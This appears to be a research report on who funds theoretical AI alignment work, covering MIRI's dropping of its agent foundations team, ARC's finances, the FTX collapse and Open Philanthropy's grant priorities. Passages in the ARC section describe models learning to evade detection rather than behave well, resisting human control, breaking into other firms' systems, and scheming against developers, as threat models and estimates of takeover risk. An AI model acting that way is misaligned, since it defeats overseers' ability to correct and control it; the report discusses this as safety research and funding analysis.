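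MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Bourgon thought even this was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. Research remained one of MIRI's three objectives, though probably a lower priority than policy and communications. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

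One staff member dissented in a note to the strategy update. The dissenter thought that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments would persuade government advisers and AI companies better than philosophical ones aimed at the public. But the dissenter wanted more empirical researchers, and wanted to use MIRI's agent foundations experience to develop theory that could support safety standards, which would also have changed the team's work considerably.

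### Money or confidence?

Lack of money probably does not explain why MIRI dropped the research, because the cuts began when it was richer than ever. MIRI dates their start to late 2020 and 2021, when Open Philanthropy's largest grant was still paying for much of the budget and the two large cryptocurrency gifts had just arrived or were about to. MIRI's spending nevertheless fell by about 30 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

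MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which auditors approved in July 2026, cover the year in which the team left and the year after.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants | $0.60 million | $2.29 million |
| Net investment income | $1.42 million | $1.79 million |
| Spending on research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Spending on outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
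| Total spending, including administration | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.24 million | $12.37 million |

MIRI began 2024 with net assets of $19.7 million, about three times what it spent that year. It was drawing on its savings because donors gave very little while it wasn't holding fundraisers. At the end of the year, its reserves still met its usual target of two years' spending, and the $9 million that donors had not restricted would have covered more than a year.

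The financial explanation still has some merit. MIRI was hiring for its new communications and governance teams, and earlier in 2024 it had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by December. It also did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research would fund a political campaign. Agent foundations salaries left less money for other hires, and MIRI's research spending almost halved the next year, although that spending includes most of its governance work and so does not show what the agent foundations team cost. But total spending rose by $1.2 million in the year after the team left, so MIRI was moving money to work it thought more useful rather than cutting costs to survive.

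The leaders' loss of confidence fits the dates much better. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it at MIRI, but as AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough, and turned to other priorities. This is MIRI's own account, and organisations sometimes prefer to give a strategic reason rather than a financial one. But both men had been publicly pessimistic about alignment research for more than two years, so they can hardly have invented the reason to cover a budget cut.

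Their pessimism was mainly about time. In the same announcement, MIRI praised some of the team's work as "stellar". Eighteen months later, in the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought the big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

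The employee also said that MIRI's leaders first ask whether something is worth doing and then look for the money, often from allies who will pay for a particular project. They seldom divide a fixed sum among competing projects. In the employee's experience, projects at MIRI have a chance only if somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. Agent foundations had lost the backing of its two sponsors, and under this system that loss mattered more than how much money MIRI had.

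### The options MIRI turned down

Before MIRI's senior leaders let the agent foundations team go, they considered giving it a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. AI Impacts, another research group, already had the second arrangement. Donors would then have paid for agent foundations separately, while MIRI's own reserves went to the new strategy. If salaries had been the main obstacle, this would have removed most of it, provided donors could be found. MIRI gave no reason for rejecting either option except that parting ways "made the most sense".

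One reader of the announcement thought the decision made little sense for an organisation campaigning for a pause, because a pause is valuable for the work people do during it, and the obvious work is research on the problems that make advanced AI dangerous. The reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for that research, and how Demski, Garrabrant and their colleagues would support themselves.

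A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. The employee was personally glad that agent foundations research existed, but said that MIRI's leaders as a group did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. The answer shows that MIRI had not given up on alignment research in general, but it doesn't really explain why MIRI refused fiscal sponsorship, which an organisation can offer to work it has only modest hopes for.

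Soares and Yudkowsky's view of a pause's purpose may explain more. According to the strategy update, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to become more intelligent first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to these enhanced humans. Anyone who accepts this will expect less from a few theorists working in 2024. The critical reader had considered this too and replied that the enhanced humans should inherit as much earlier work as possible.

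The value of keeping agent foundations research going before a pause depends largely on how long the pause would last. A reader of the strategy update made a similar argument about mind uploading, saying that researchers should start building the field beforehand in case the pause turned out to be short or fragile, but could start from scratch if it were going to last indefinitely. MIRI was campaigning for a very long pause, which would leave time to train a new generation of theorists. A pause of three or four years would not, so it would be much more useful to a field that already had experienced people at work.

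Another observer at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake, and wrote an open letter against the decision but did not publish it. In it, the observer argued that this kind of research might prove critical, and that theorists should be ready for a time when AI could help them with it. After talking to the team, the observer decided that the researchers would be better off leaving MIRI, which had little hope for their work, for an institution of their own where they could raise money and set their own agenda. Others thought a separation might help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial political positions and the theorists could approach funders who disliked those positions. These arguments assumed that the new institution would be created.

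### Where the researchers went

Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to MIRI's decision process, and then more to grant applications and job hunting. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with much the same research.

Demski opened a Patreon page because he preferred to be paid by many people who valued his work rather than regularly justify it in grant applications. Readers pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest subscription level to earn a salary, and urged him to add more expensive levels. Someone promptly signed up at $500. Demski did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

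He did find money, but only for a year or two at a time. In January 2026 he reported in *Understanding Trust project update* that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would pay for it in 2026, and that he was now looking for money for 2027. In the spring of 2025 he had supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and two of them became co-authors of his 2024 paper on tiling.

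Several former members of the team looked for a shared home in the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on their behalf. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations*, a copy of SFF's list of grants, records two awards to AFFINE in 2025, $79,000 for algorithm design and $165,000 for technical research. Tallinn funded both, and the money went through Ashgro, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor. The total of $244,000 was modest even for that round, in which SFF recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute.

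Someone involved in AFFINE described the grants as relatively small and said that the researchers still had no institutional home. Most of them seemed likely to go on applying for money separately. Money was not the only difficulty. A few weeks after the announcement, the team's adviser on setting up an organisation had reported that its members had not agreed on a leadership structure or a research agenda. Another commenter doubted that they should try to agree on an agenda, because each might do better work by following their own ideas. That may be right for research, but funders can more easily support an institution with a director and a plan than several independent researchers.

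By 2026 AFFINE had turned to training newcomers. It held a month-long seminar in a Czech château for thirty participants, with Demski among the mentors. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, its organisers argue that newcomers choose well-defined problems because funders and training programmes favour work that produces visible results within months, even though nobody has yet stated the central problems of alignment satisfactorily. Participants at first struggled to believe that nobody would judge them on output. According to one of them, the organisers called a halt midway because people were still too focused on producing presentable work. Asked a month after the seminar whether they would recommend it, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they enjoyed it but not that it improved their research.

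The organisers also think AI progress makes this training more important. AI systems have become very good at technical mathematics and other problems with a clear test of success, so the organisers expect people to be needed mainly to work out which questions to ask. They quote Demski, who says that with Claude 4.8 he can "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way he couldn't before. If AI speeds up theoretical work this much, Soares and Yudkowsky may have underestimated what the team could achieve in a few years. But the same systems also bring dangerous AI closer, so the results may still come too late.

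AFFINE has very little money for any of this. On Manifund, it asked for enough to pay its three organisers the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, planned for January 2027, and raised the money to hold it. They also hope to start a longer fellowship and eventually a research hub. Their Manifund account recorded one project donation, of $10,000.

Some agent foundations researchers work at MIRI. In spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, both with the job title "Research", but not Garrabrant or Demski. Fallenstein co-wrote the paper on self-verifying logic that did best in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. Eisenstat's staff biography at MIRI describes work on the foundations of reasoning and agency, including logical uncertainty. It is unclear whether Eisenstat or Fallenstein left in 2024 and later returned.

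Eisenstat's recent work is on condensation, his theory of how a reasoner forms concepts. It concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities that people use to make sense of what they observe, as a doctor uses the idea of an infection to connect a fever with a cough. Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a long review, compares the theory with research by John Wentworth, an independent theorist, on "natural abstractions", the concepts that different minds might be expected to share. Demski hopes condensation will help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) in a way that still works when a system changes its basic picture of the world. That would matter for tiling, since a successor more intelligent than its maker may well use different concepts.

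Garrabrant and Eisenstat also co-wrote *Factored space models*, a paper about cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. *Natural abstractions*, part of Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, lists the paper with condensation and Wentworth's work and estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the whole area. A few people with separate employers and funders have therefore continued the research since the team ended.

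Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications team and then helped Yudkowsky write and launch a book, left early in 2026 to work with Wentworth on natural abstractions. When a reader was surprised that MIRI was still involved in such research, Duleba (2026) replied in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, though it was now a much smaller part of MIRI's work. MIRI did not want to halt AI forever, so somebody would eventually need a technical solution. Duleba was by then independent and waiting for SFF to decide on an application.

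### What MIRI's donors pay for now

In December 2025 MIRI resumed fundraising. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and wanted to have $16 million, enough for two years at its projected budget, so it asked for $6 million (MIRI, 2025). SFF had offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors dollar for dollar.

The fundraiser drew a good response but fell well short of its target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, most of it after Christmas, and SFF added its full $1.6 million. More than half the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced gifts from donors who had been generous in earlier booms. It expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest.

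That became unnecessary after an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraiser and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million and, by MIRI's estimate, roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz supplied 61 per cent of the total. Although hundreds of people contributed, the effective number of funders was about 2.4, almost exactly the same as for the large gifts available to MIRI from 2020.

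MIRI raised the money for its campaign against superintelligence. In its appeal, it described the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its governance team's draft of an international agreement to halt development, and plans to hire for both. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, mostly into governance. It mentioned alignment research only to say that it continued to support "a small amount" in-house. Moskovitz's gift alone was about forty times as large as AFFINE's two grants from SFF.

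MIRI gave no separate budget for alignment research, but its staff list puts an upper limit on how many people do it full-time. Of 26 leaders and staff in spring 2026, only four, including Eisenstat and Fallenstein, had a research title that did not mention governance. In November, MIRI's latest updates included a memo on Chinese statements about AI and the launch of a news channel called *AI StopWatch*. In the notes to its audited accounts, however, MIRI still says that it pursues its mission by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

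## Who has paid for ARC's work on heuristic arguments?

Outsiders can't say exactly who paid for ARC's work on heuristic arguments. ARC reported income of more than $20 million from 2021 to 2024, and public records link less than half of that to a named donor. Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are its largest known general supporters, and together they awarded it about $3.7 million in 2022. Most of the known donors gave to ARC as a whole, and for part of this time ARC also had a second team, which tested AI models.

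Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI. In early 2022 it had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring*, a job advertisement, offered new researchers between $150,000 and $400,000 a year. The team worked almost entirely with pen and paper, so it needed money mainly for salaries.

The table gives totals from ARC's tax filings, as reproduced in three databases of nonprofits: Grantable for 2021 and 2024, Intellispect for 2022, and Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* for 2023.

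| Year | Income | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48 million | $0.15 million | +$0.32 million |
| 2022 | $4.5 million | $1.4 million | +$3.1 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | +$3.77 million |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | −$3.83 million |

### The grants on record

OpenBook, a website that tracks donations in and around effective altruism, lists three donors to ARC. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, a copy of the OpenBook entry, gives $2.18 million from Tallinn, $265,000 from Open Philanthropy and $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all in 2022. Tallinn's share is 86.6 per cent, so the effective number of funders is

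1/(0.866² + 0.105² + 0.029²) ≈ 1.3.

On these figures ARC depended on Tallinn almost completely.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC, more than a fifth of the roughly $9.5 million in the round and more than twice the next-largest grant. Tallinn gave the money through SFF. The round had six advisers, whom SFF calls recommenders, including Scott Garrabrant of MIRI's agent foundations team. Each recommender estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. Open Philanthropy's committee for MIRI gave enthusiasts a similar influence by averaging.

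OpenBook omits a second grant from Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* lists as $1.25 million over two years, awarded in November 2022. Including it brings Open Philanthropy's total to $1,515,000, or 40 per cent of the known general grants, and lowers Tallinn's share to 58 per cent. The effective number of funders rises from 1.3 to 2.0, so ARC was far less dependent on a single person than it appeared without this grant.

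Both of Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support. It explained them in a few lines, saying that ARC aimed to find techniques that could be adopted in existing systems and scale to future ones. Neither grant came with anything like the 2016 review of MIRI. But Open Philanthropy already had ties to ARC. Christiano had advised it on MIRI, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky served for a time as ARC's secretary and treasurer. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's former programme officer for AI risk, was on ARC's board by 2024. These ties probably helped Open Philanthropy understand ARC better than an outside funder could have, but they also made its support weaker evidence that an independent judge would rate the research highly.

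### The FTX grant

Earlier in 2022, the FTX Foundation, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave ARC $1.25 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, owing its customers billions of dollars. ARC decided that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. In 2024 ARC returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate.

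In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC called returning FTX's grant a particularly straightforward decision, because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. The grant equaled nearly eleven months of ARC's spending at its 2022 rate. Open Philanthropy's second grant was for the same amount and came in the month FTX collapsed. It may have replaced the FTX money, but Open Philanthropy did not describe it that way.

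ARC returned the FTX money, so it again relied on Tallinn and Open Philanthropy for nearly all of its known general support. If it had been able to keep the money, it would have had a third substantial funder, and its effective number of funders for 2022 would have been about 2.9.

### Why the trackers miss so much

The three grants listed by OpenBook add up to $2.52 million, about an eighth of the income ARC reported from 2021 to 2024. Trackers like OpenBook depend on funders announcing their grants. American charities must report how much they receive, but most can keep their donors' names out of the public version of their tax filings. An unannounced gift made directly by a wealthy person would therefore count toward ARC's total income but appear in none of the lists.

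Other databases start from the donors' tax filings, which leaves a different gap. Granted's *Alignment Research Center* uses the form that private foundations file, so it lists only Good Ventures as a funder and omits Tallinn.

Cause IQ's broader list of grants for ARC's 2023 filing year names the $1.25 million from Good Ventures, $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA and $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity whose members pledge to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. It also counts four other grants. The grantmaker named is not always the original donor. Effective Ventures housed several projects that made grants with other people's donations, so its $1.5 million may have come from one large donor or many small ones.

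Adding Founders Pledge, Effective Ventures and FTX to the 2022 grants brings the identified total to about $8.4 million, or 41 per cent of four years' income. ARC's effective number of funders over the whole period depends heavily on who gave the remaining $11.9 million. It was about 2 if Tallinn gave all of it, and nearly 30 if it came from a large number of small donors. The second case is much less likely, given how this field raises money, but it is consistent with the public figures.

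ARC also raised money from the public through an online appeal. It expected to spend the donations on theory, but they were legally unrestricted, and only people planning to give more than $10,000 could ask for a restriction. Christiano's unpaid work was another contribution, though it appears in no list of grants. He was running ARC in 2023 and took no salary that year, when ARC paid some of its technical staff almost $200,000.

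### The evaluations team leaves

ARC's other team, ARC Evals, developed a method in 2023 for evaluating language-model agents on realistic tasks and did exploratory tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release. ARC reported 28 employees in its 2023 filing, up from 8 at the end of 2022. Its theory team hired only two people in that time, so evaluations must account for most of the growth.

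ARC's evaluations team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), around the end of 2023. Founders Pledge had restricted its grant to this team, so none of the money was for heuristic arguments. The grant was the largest that Cause IQ lists for the year.

ARC's income fell from $10.0 million in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, its first year without the evaluations team, which had become METR. This does not prove that evaluations had attracted the other half, because one large gift can distort a single year's income. Kindora, a service that helps charities find grants, lists a payment of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR, with "program spin-off" as its purpose. That was equal to 61 per cent of what ARC held at the end of 2023, and more than the $3.7 million it held a year later. The payment was not new support, since donors had first given the money to ARC, but it suggests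 that by 2023 they were putting at least as much into testing existing models as into theory, even though ARC had begun with theory alone.

The theory team paused hiring in January 2024, just after the split, and expected to resume in the second half of the year, according to an update to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. The accounts suggest that its finances were sound that year, despite looking alarming at first.

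### Reading the 2024 filing

ARC reported income of $5,219,369 in 2024. Only $36 of this came from investments, so ARC relied on donations. It reported expenses of $9,054,183, leaving a deficit of $3.83 million, and its total assets fell by half. From these figures alone, ARC might appear to have been spending far beyond its means.

The estimate of what ARC spent on its own work depends on when it paid METR. Kindora dates the payment to 2025, but prints it beside totals that match the 2024 filing. Grantable lists a single grant of about $4.5 million in 2024. ARC's expenses for 2024 also suggest that they included the transfer. Otherwise, ARC would have spent 44 per cent more on its own work than in 2023, even though a whole team had left. The seven people whose pay the filing lists earned a total of $1.3 million. Jacob Hilton, then ARC's president, earned the most, at $328,284.

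Taking out the transfer reverses the result:

- Expenses without the transfer: $9,054,183 − $4,553,935 = $4,500,248
- Income minus those expenses: $5,219,369 − $4,500,248 = $719,121

So the apparent deficit becomes a surplus of about $0.7 million. If some of the year's donations were meant for METR and only passed through ARC, the true surplus was smaller.

The FTX repayment shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. ARC seems to have counted the FTX grant as income when it arrived. Its surpluses from 2021 to 2023 add up to about $7.2 million, close to the $7.4 million in assets it reported at the end of 2023. If ARC had recorded the grant as a debt, its assets should have exceeded those surpluses by about $1.25 million. The repayment therefore probably reduced the 2024 result as well. Excluding both payments, ARC took in about $2 million more than it spent, and its own work cost roughly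 $3.3 million.

At that rate, the $3.7 million ARC had left would have lasted a little over a year. This is a reasonable reserve for a small team with loyal donors, but it is about half of what MIRI aims to hold and would not pay for much expansion.

### Christiano's case for ARC

Christiano stopped leading ARC to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but kept a seat on ARC's board. In 2026 he returned as executive director, and Hilton became vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research and expected the organisation to grow rapidly.

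Christiano returned because he thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work. He sees most alignment research as trying to shape how models generalise from training, prevent malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. He considers this research valuable but thinks all of it could fail at once. Suppose developers penalise every bad action they catch. A model might learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid being caught, and the two look the same in training. If a model of the second kind became capable enough to stop people from regaining control, further training could not correct it. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

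In that case, he argues, other safety work would give researchers months or years, not decades, to find a new approach. Those months would be chaotic, and the few people who understood the problem would be busy with immediate threats. AI systems might help, but their conceptual work could be superficial or hard to check. He therefore wants researchers to do some of the thinking now. He also doesn't expect them to learn much by waiting to see how the methods fail, because he thinks a model that hacks a company to score well on a test would only have to become more capable to threaten a government.

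ARC is Christiano's preferred backup plan, and it depends on two assumptions. The first, of which he is confident, is that everything a computer program does has an explanation of the kind mathematicians and physicists look for. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, and ARC hopes a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

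Overall, he estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of its work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of eliminating the risk entirely would reduce it from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. His estimated reduction is only a fifth as large because success would leave some risk and some of the work might have happened anyway.

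ARC was more hopeful when it began. Its 2022 job advertisement gave perhaps even odds that its goal, a method that works in every plausible situation, was achievable at all. The newer estimate of 10 per cent is not directly comparable, because it includes a deadline. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff once gave MIRI's theory roughly the same 10 per cent chance, and the argument for funding ARC is much the same. At its 2024 rate of spending, three years of ARC would cost between $10 million and $14 million. That is very little to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, so a donor's decision depends almost entirely on whether Christiano's estimate is right. He has thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone, but he is also asking others to join the work.

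ARC is now making a specific technical bet, and he thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. MIRI could not offer donors that prospect.

### Objections and replies

One reader could not see how Christiano could say both that today's systems are misaligned and that existing methods have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of holding up. The reader argued that methods that fail on current models can hardly "scale" to superhuman ones. Christiano replied that he counted the methods as breaking down only if developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. By that definition, the methods can hold up even if a model misbehaves fairly often.

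His clarification exposed a weakness in his case. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that companies will apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. If so, a new theory would help much less than better security, monitoring and management at the companies, and he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

The same reader went further and denied that any alignment technique now in use has a real chance of scaling. The reader argued that most of what companies call alignment is adjusting the tasks they train their models on, and that supervision is so poor that companies took weeks to notice their models breaking into other firms. Christiano counted such adjustments as existing techniques and thought they were more likely to help than the reader did, but he did not pursue the argument. If the reader is right, the chance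 of a breakdown is well above 30 per cent. That would strengthen the case for a backup plan, though not necessarily for ARC's.

Time is a more serious difficulty. In a November 2026 podcast interview, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026). ARC has not yet fully explained any non-trivial structure that a neural network has learned. If superintelligence does arrive within a year, ARC's researchers may have only months to build a working tool.

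### Who is paying for the expansion?

When he announced his return, Christiano advertised for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of ARC's research, and promised to hire more researchers within months. He did not name a donor who would pay for these hires. ARC's known reserves at the end of 2024 would not have covered rapid growth for long, so it must either have raised a lot of money since then or expect to.

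The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. Xu, Eric Neyman and David Matolcsi, who were researchers there in 2024, are no longer listed. ARC usually hires people after a ten-week research visit, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of two weeks there in late 2025. The physicist compared ARC to a university computer science group, with regular meetings, papers and problems on a whiteboard. Hiring this way lets both sides test the match with little commitment, but makes it harder for ARC to grow quickly.

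### A seat on OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across both organizations. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

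In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

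So far the position has not stopped him from speaking publicly about AI risk. In September he estimated the risk of losing control of AI over the next year at 4 per cent. By November, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems.

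METR's departure from ARC makes Christiano's position there easier to defend. If the evaluations team had stayed, ARC would now be testing the models of a company that its own director helps oversee. Christiano was also once a board member and technical adviser at METR, but METR's staff page *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated. ARC's present research is also less exposed to such conflicts of interest, because anyone can check a proof or test an estimator against sampling.

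Funding could still create a conflict of interest for ARC. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, so it is an obvious place for a growing research group to apply. Christiano also works one day a week as an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said that as a government adviser he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It set out no such rule for ARC. Christiano is ARC's president and executive director and one of its three board members, so if ARC applied to the Foundation, he would be on both sides of the grant unless he stepped aside.

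## Why did large donors put most of their money into other safety work?

The few large funders that supported both MIRI and ARC spent most of their AI safety money between 2022 and 2025 on other work, chiefly experiments on existing models, tests of what the models can do, and training for new researchers. Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, usually expected to learn more from experiments than from theory, doubted that it could tell good theory from bad, and for much of the period had hardly anyone to read proposals. It did accept that theory might one day be indispensable.

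### What FTX's collapse took away

For most of 2022, researchers could apply to another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February with money mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In its first public update, the Future Fund (2022) wrote that it mainly aimed to test new ways of giving money away that year. It had tried an open call for applications and a regranting programme, in which chosen individuals received budgets to distribute. Regranting suited speculative work because an applicant mainly had to convince one person who understood it. The fund also made small grants to individual alignment researchers.

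*ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public list, also includes $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant on top of language models, and $490,000 for a summer programme in machine learning safety. The grant to Ought equalled about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy recommended for technical AI safety work in all of 2022, which Ajeya Cotra, who ran those grants, estimated at about $25 million (Cotra, 2023, *New roles on my team*).

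The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they apologised that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients were left without the money, while others tried to repay what they had received before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). ARC, which had other supporters, gave up its grant voluntarily. A theorist living on a single grant was much more exposed. These losses are hard to count because the fund's public lists show the grants it announced, not the ones it failed to pay.

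Open Philanthropy tried to replace some of the lost funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Stern invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply. Most of the applicants Cotra assessed were academics, not independent groups. She had just begun making grants, and this work took up all her time until about January 2023. Open Philanthropy had no other full-time grantmaker for technical research, so the collapse also deprived other applicants of its attention for several months.

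### Three totals for the same year

Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reports a 2024 total of $168 million in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), but that total also covers security and fieldbuilding (programmes that train people and help them enter the field). If both figures are right, alignment and oversight research made up about 7 per cent of the total, and theory was only part of that research.

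*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives a third total, based on Open Philanthropy's grant database in autumn 2024. It counts $28 million of technical grants so far that year, 68 per cent of them for evaluations, which are tests of what models can do. Excluding evaluations, it puts the funder's technical grants at $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83 per cent in two years.

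The fall was probably smaller than that. The author sorted most grants by name alone, and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker pointed out that some approved grants were not yet on the website. The 2022 figure is also two and a half times Cotra's estimate for that year, so the two must cover different things. The author also charted theory as a separate cluster, but the yearly totals combine it with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and training programmes, so they are of little use for tracking theory funding.

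Evaluation work grew as governments and companies were discussing "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to pause training or improve security if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy argued that such promises depend on accurate evaluations, and in 2024 it finished a $25 million programme on benchmarks for AI agents. *Ajeya Cotra*, a Schmidt Sciences staff profile, lists the programme among her projects to support empirical research. The database's critic worried that evaluations would help people understand very well how dangerous AI arrives without preventing anyone from building it. The grantmaker replied that clear evidence of what models can do might persuade people to pay for safeguards.

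Open Philanthropy leaned towards experiments before the FTX collapse and the arrival of ChatGPT, so neither can explain the preference. In 2021 Beckstead and Bergal launched a call for alignment projects, limited to work with deep learning systems. Its four research directions, none of them mainly theoretical, were measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, with progress reports due every six months. According to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), the call led to $14.5 million in grants in April 2022.

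### The call for proposals of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was broader. It offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good proposals arrived. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face a high bar. Two of the 21, the study of inductive biases and conceptual work on risk, were plainly theoretical, and two others had room for theorists.

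| Research area | What it included | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Using a model's internals to estimate outputs too rare for random sampling to find | Favourite |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Why networks generalise as they do, and whether training tends to produce models that scheme against their developers | Ordinary |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Arguments about future risks and research plans, and the nature of agency | High bar |
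| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Entirely new research agendas | High bar |

Theory therefore made up between a tenth and a fifth of the areas listed, but Open Philanthropy may not have divided the money in the same proportion.

White-box estimation is ARC's own research problem, and Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, the detailed guide to the call, describes it as a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The guide recommends settings where ordinary sampling can still measure the rare event, so that researchers can check their estimates against the truth. But Open Philanthropy warned that research on agency, the subject of agent foundations, had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and advised anyone considering more than one area to choose another.

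Open Philanthropy gave the same warning, word for word, about designing more transparent AI models, an area where applicants must build and test a language model. Its caution about agency research was therefore partly caution about any attractive idea with a poor record. Among theoretical projects, it preferred those that researchers could check against a real network.

### The case for experiments, and the theorists' replies

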